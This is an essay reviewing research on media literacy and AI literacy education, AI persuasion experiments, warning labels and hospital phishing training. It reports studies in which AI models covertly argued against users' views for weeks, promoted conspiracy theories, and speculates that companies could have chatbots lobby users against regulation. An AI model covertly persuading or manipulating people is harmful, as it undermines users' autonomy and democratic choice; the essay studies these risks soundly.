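The best evidence for teaching media literacy in schools comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial there with 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. The pupils signed up for a free government course without knowing its subject. The researchers then picked about half the villages at random for a media literacy course of four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks. Pupils in the other villages learned conversational English, so that both groups would have a similar classroom experience.

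The media literacy classes covered the harm false claims do, the biases of readers and news outlets, and ways to check a source before sharing a claim. In the last class, pupils acted out a family dinner where a child responds to a parent who has shared a false story. The examples were all about health, and many pupils held dangerous beliefs about it. Among those who took the English course, 55% thought exorcism could cure a snake bite.

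In the weeks after the course, pupils rated the accuracy of eight health claims, four true and four false. Only two of the eight had come up in class. The researchers measured *discernment*, the ability to believe the true claims and reject the false ones, so pupils got no credit for believing or doubting everything. Pupils in the media literacy villages scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the pupils who took English. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the media literacy villages did better than about 63% of the pupils who took English.

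Four months later, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils and found that most of the improvement remained, now 0.26 standard deviations. The pupils who had taken media literacy were also better at judging political news, which the course had not covered, and their parents had become more discerning too. These are impressive results for six hours of teaching, which is less than Beijing's schools must spend on AI every year.

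A national programme might not do as well. The organisers chose 50 media literacy teachers, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, from 400 applicants. A different consultant recruited the English teachers, so part of the effect may come from better teaching. The organisers avoided staff from Bihar's public schools, who are often overburdened or absent, but a government that wanted to reach every child would have to rely on them. On the other hand, the results count everyone in the chosen villages, and only about half the pupils attended all four classes. The effect on those who attended was larger.

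Earlier media literacy experiments had been less successful. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of in-person training with 1,224 people during India's 2019 elections and found no detectable effect. Amar and colleagues report that such experiments have had modest benefits in richer countries and mostly none in poorer ones. Most of these experiments used a short video or a list of tips that took a few minutes to read.

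Amar and colleagues suspect that people need repeated lessons. That is plausible, but the Bihar course also differed from the earlier training in its pupils, subject and official certificate, and nobody randomly assigned people to a long or short course. The journalist Chana Schoenberger reports that the team plans a trial in Brazilian public schools comparing two ways of teaching media literacy.

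### Better judgement and the same behaviour

The Bihar trial also tested pupils' behaviour in two ways. Pupils entered a lottery and chose either a respected newspaper or an entertainment magazine as the subscription they would win. The researchers invited them to become "truth ambassadors", who would give up time to correct false rumours in their community during a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices.

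Boys who had taken the course were more willing to act, but girls were not. Amar and colleagues think this is because local customs make it harder for girls to take on a public role. Most pupils in both groups also gave the most favourable answers possible, which left little room for improvement. So the course may have changed behaviour in ways these two tests could not detect. Pupils also said they were less likely to pass on a friend's false story, but they were no more willing to tell the friend it was false.

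A course like this can also make people doubt what is true. Just after the classes, the pupils who had taken media literacy were slightly less likely than the others to believe the true claims, but this difference had disappeared four months later. Amar and colleagues consider a little extra doubt acceptable in India, where leading news channels in 2025 passed off video game clips as real combat footage. The trade-off would be worse in a country with reliable news, or for a patient who starts to doubt good advice from her doctor.

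### Learning to question a chatbot

AI literacy teaching has had some success too, though in a smaller and weaker trial. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and why they go wrong. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to help solve six science problems, each of which came with a suggested question to ask it. The pupils were not told that half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed to give a good answer.

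| What pupils did when the suggested question was poor | After the workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the question as it was | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using it | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and did modestly better on the problems. These results are observed behaviour, the third of the four levels of evidence, but they come from a classroom test only two days after the lesson. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The trial did not test whether pupils would check a chatbot's facts against another source, which China's new framework expects of junior secondary pupils.

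Clerc and colleagues also gave the pupils questionnaires about AI and their thinking habits, but the answers did not reliably predict how pupils handled the chatbot. A school that measures AI literacy by asking pupils how well they understand AI may therefore learn very little.

People can also trust a chatbot too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed how students used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. Students ignored a correct suggestion and gave their own wrong answer in 46 attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 13. A course that taught such students only to be suspicious could do more harm than good.

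Knowing a subject does not always protect people from bad advice. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment in which doctors received advice about chest X-rays. The doctors' diagnoses got worse when the advice was wrong, whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Changing the product may work better than training the user. Liu and colleagues describe another experiment, with 199 participants, that compared versions of an AI adviser. Versions that made people think harder about the recommendations reduced over-reliance more than versions that simply explained them. People liked the more demanding versions less, so a company competing for users has a reason not to adopt them.

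### How persuasive is AI?

A chatbot can mislead someone by accident, but a political campaign or a fraudster can also instruct one to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, AI moved their ratings by about 13 points on average, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3.

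The AI models seem to have won by giving people more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they did no better than coached debaters.

This is a problem for media literacy, which teaches people to stop and check claims. The AI made about 37 factual claims per 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, and checking just one can take several minutes. People also couldn't tell which claims most needed checking. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

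AI also changed how people used real money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizeable effects on political behaviour, not just opinions.

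Most of this influence wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a campaign that reaches voters a few days before an election would not need its effect to last that long.

False beliefs can be more dangerous than changed opinions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially strengthen their belief in the theory as well as weaken it. A later correction reversed the harm, which is encouraging for fact-checkers, but they would still need to reach the people who were misled.

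Costello and colleagues also found that instructing a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such safeguards protect everyone who uses the model, including people who have never taken a course, but they don't protect people from someone who uses a different model.

### One point in eight weeks

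Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use than a fifteen-minute conversation with a chatbot that is openly trying to change a person's political views, which few people have. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

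Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a persuasive conversation.

The result doesn't show that covert persuasion is harmless. The experiment covered one policy, which people may seldom have mentioned to their chatbot. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers on many subjects for several years might have more influence, and a shift of 1 point among hundreds of millions of users could decide a close election. But people who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot already have some protection against covert persuasion, and education can't add much to that.

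Campaigns have trouble getting people to talk to their AI. A Democratic firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent more than 3 million texts before the November 2026 midterm elections, and that just over 1% of them, or over 35,000, had led to conversations between voters and its AI. If every text went to a different person, and every conversation were as persuasive as those in the British experiments, the average opinion among everyone texted would move by about 0.15 points on a 100-point scale.

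Advertising reaches more people but is less persuasive. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). In the midterms, sponsors spent more than $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements. The advertisements did not seem to sway the result, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, and the Democrats won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted.

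Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world. That may be too strong, because an effect of a point or two would be hard to see in a landslide, and CNA's experts warned that some foreign operations may not have been discovered. But the evidence so far suggests that the danger depends as much on how many people AI reaches as on how persuasive it is.

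### Do warnings help?

A warning may help people resist persuasion by an AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade people and may present only one side of an issue. All participants then discussed politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally.

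The warning cut the change in people's views by half, but that was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because their views had not moved very far to begin with. People also read the warning just before the conversation and gave their final answers just after. Like the question that reminded Dutch bankers of their oath, it was a well-timed reminder, and we don't know whether a lesson at school would have the same effect years later.

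Other experiments found no benefit from similar information:

| What people knew | Did it reduce the AI's influence? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot might have instructions to persuade them | Yes, by about half |
| The AI helping them write an article was biased | No |
| An AI system had written the argument they were reading | No |

UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study of biased AI writing help with 2,500 participants. Participants moved towards the AI's position whether the researchers warned them before the task, afterwards or not at all. About half of the people who used a biased chatbot in another experiment noticed the bias, but it influenced them as much as it influenced the rest, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* covers a study of 1,601 Americans, in which policy arguments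 shifted opinions by nearly 10 points whether people thought an AI system or a human expert had written them.

One explanation is that people learned what to watch for from the successful warning. Readers can't learn from a "written by AI" label that anything is missing from the argument, and the argument may be good. People who write with an AI system's help may also come to see its suggestions as their own ideas, and so find those suggestions hard to resist even after a warning. These explanations are guesses, because no single experiment has compared all three situations.

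Warnings are hard to deliver in practice because the person doing the persuading usually controls the conversation, and a fraudster will not tell people that his chatbot is selective with the facts. The warning has to come from elsewhere, such as a messaging app, a regulator or the target's own memory of a lesson. If it comes from memory, how long the lesson lasts matters a great deal. The effects of the Bihar course held up well for four months, but other kinds of training fade faster. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of workplace courses in coping with stress and change, in which the average benefit fell from 0.26 standard deviations to 0.07 by the later follow-ups.

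### Phishing training at a hospital

Phishing is the clearest test of whether training protects people from deception at work, because employers can see who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight monthly tests in 2023. Each month the hospital sent every employee a fake phishing message. Employees who clicked saw either a training page or, if they were in the randomly chosen comparison group, an ordinary error message.

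On average, the share of messages that employees clicked on was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the comparison group. The wording of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about changes to the holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

The hospital also required staff to take a general security course every year. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison was not randomised, but it gives no evidence that the course protected anyone.

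The results were poor partly because few staff read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than people who received one but didn't finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or they may already have been more careful. But staff who completed several pages of plain advice were more likely to click afterwards.

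Other large trials had similar results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which training did not help and may have made people slightly more careless. In a smaller follow-up, trained staff did no better than staff who received only an email warning of consequences if they clicked again. Perhaps training helps mostly by reminding people that phishing exists.

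Earlier studies had been much more favourable, but many tested laboratory volunteers who spent several minutes on the material, whereas a nurse in the middle of a shift has other work to do. The Bihar pupils, by contrast, were taught in a classroom and worked towards a certificate. Training at work might do better if employers gave people paid time for it, though Ho and colleagues warn against simply making staff spend longer on the same pages.

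AI could easily cancel out the gains from training. Click rates at the hospital differed by 29 percentage points between the least and most tempting messages, 17 times the benefit of training. If AI helps criminals write even slightly more tempting messages, trained staff may click more often than untrained staff did in 2023.

### The weakest link

Even much better training might not keep criminals out of a company's network. Suppose a firm has 50 employees, each with a 10% chance of clicking on a phishing message, and one click is enough to let the attacker in. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the attacker has about a 99.5% chance of success.

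Now suppose that a course halves each person's chance of clicking, to 5%. The attacker's chance of success falls only to 92.3%.

| Each person's chance of clicking | Average number who click | Chance that at least one clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 8.3% (the hospital's average improvement) | 4.2 | 98.7% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92.3% |
| 1.4% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 10% |

Training would have to prevent 86% of clicks to bring the attacker's chance of success down to about a half. This assumes that employees decide independently. In a real office, a message may fool many people or nobody, depending on how convincing it is, but the attacker can try again next month.

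Training helps more if the firm has other defences. Suppose the firm also requires a second proof of identity at log-in, which stops nine out of ten attacks that begin with a click. The attacker's chance of success is then 39.5% without training and 22.2% with training that halves the clicks. Training therefore reduces the attacker's chance by 17 percentage points, compared with 7 without the log-in check. A firm with money for only one measure should still buy the log-in check, which reduces the attacker's chance far more than training does.

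Employers could also train people to report suspicious messages, because one employee's report can protect everyone else. If each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of reporting a message, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If each has a 4% chance, it rises to 87%. The security team can then delete the message from every inbox, though it may be too late if someone has already clicked. An hour of training seems better used to teach reporting than to try to stop all 50 people from ever making a mistake.

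### Harms that fall on one person at a time

Education is more effective when each person's mistake harms mainly that person. If 10,000 retired people in a town each have a 2% chance of losing money this year to a caller who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice, about 200 of them will lose money. A course that reaches half of the 10,000 and halves their risk would reduce that number to about 150. The 50 people spared would benefit even if their neighbours didn't take the course. Much the same is true of people who follow a chatbot's bad medical advice or trust its invented legal references, except that a professional's mistake may harm a patient or client instead.

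The benefit depends on who takes the course. If only the most careful half of the town enrols, and their risk was 1% before the course, it spares 25 people instead of 50. The criminals may also respond by making more calls.

Rumours are different because people pass them on. Suppose each person who believes a false story convinces an average of 1.2 others. The story will spread until it runs out of new people to convince. If education makes people share it 20% less often, each believer convinces only 0.96 others, and the story dies out. A small change in behaviour can then protect people who have had no lessons. The Bihar trial gives some reason for hope, since pupils said they would share fewer false stories and their parents also became more discerning, but the researchers did not measure what pupils actually shared.

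Halving the number of voters whom AI misleads changes who wins an election only if the margin is small, although voters may have reasons besides the result not to want to be misled.

Education can't directly prevent the worst harms. Teaching people to spot false headlines won't stop a terrorist from using an AI model to design a weapon, or keep a company from losing control of a system during training. At most, a well-informed public might respond better to the resulting emergency.

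### Could voters demand safer AI?

Education might still reduce these risks indirectly, if people who understand them vote for politicians who regulate AI companies. For this to work, a course has to change what people believe about AI, and they have to care enough to act on those beliefs. Politicians then have to respond with a law that makes the technology safer. No trial seems to have followed people through even the first two steps, from lessons to votes.

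The nearest evidence comes from other subjects. Amar and colleagues cite a study in Mali which found that civic education helped citizens make more informed voting decisions. But in their own trial, a course that clearly improved pupils' judgement did not make them more willing, overall, to volunteer some of their time to help their own community. Campaigning for AI regulation would also take time, and its benefit is harder to see.

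Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle to a registration rule. Most adults in the British poll that BCS paid for already wanted people in high-impact AI roles to register, though few of them can have taken a course on the subject. If most voters already support a rule that does not exist, teaching more of them to support it may achieve little. A campaign might do better to persuade supporters to make the rule a condition of their vote.

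Governments also decide what schools teach. Schoenberger reports a worry that politicians who benefit from misinformation will not want pupils to learn to recognise it. A government that hopes to lead the world in AI has a similar reason to omit lessons that might turn voters against the industry. Lessons can also make citizens less critical. Amar and colleagues mention research in China which found that a new school curriculum made pupils view their country more favourably.

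AI companies could influence the same voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the firms that build the most persuasive models can decide which positions those models argue for. If a law threatened its business, a company could have its chatbot explain the case against the law to anyone who asked. The covert persuasion experiment suggests that this would persuade only a small share of users, but that might be enough for a company with a billion of them.

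Voters may also demand rules that do not work. People who have just learned about deepfakes would naturally ask for labels on AI-generated content, and a public that had learned only to fear AI might be satisfied with them. The EU's AI Act and several American bills include labeling rules. Labels can help people find out where a picture or an article came from, but the study of 1,601 Americans found that they did not make AI-written arguments any less persuasive.

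The voter route would not be difficult to test. A school system about to introduce AI lessons could choose at random which districts start a year early. Researchers could then compare how many parents and older pupils in each district write to their representatives about AI or sign a petition. They should also record what people ask for, because even a thousand letters asking for labels would do little to stop a company from losing control of a model.
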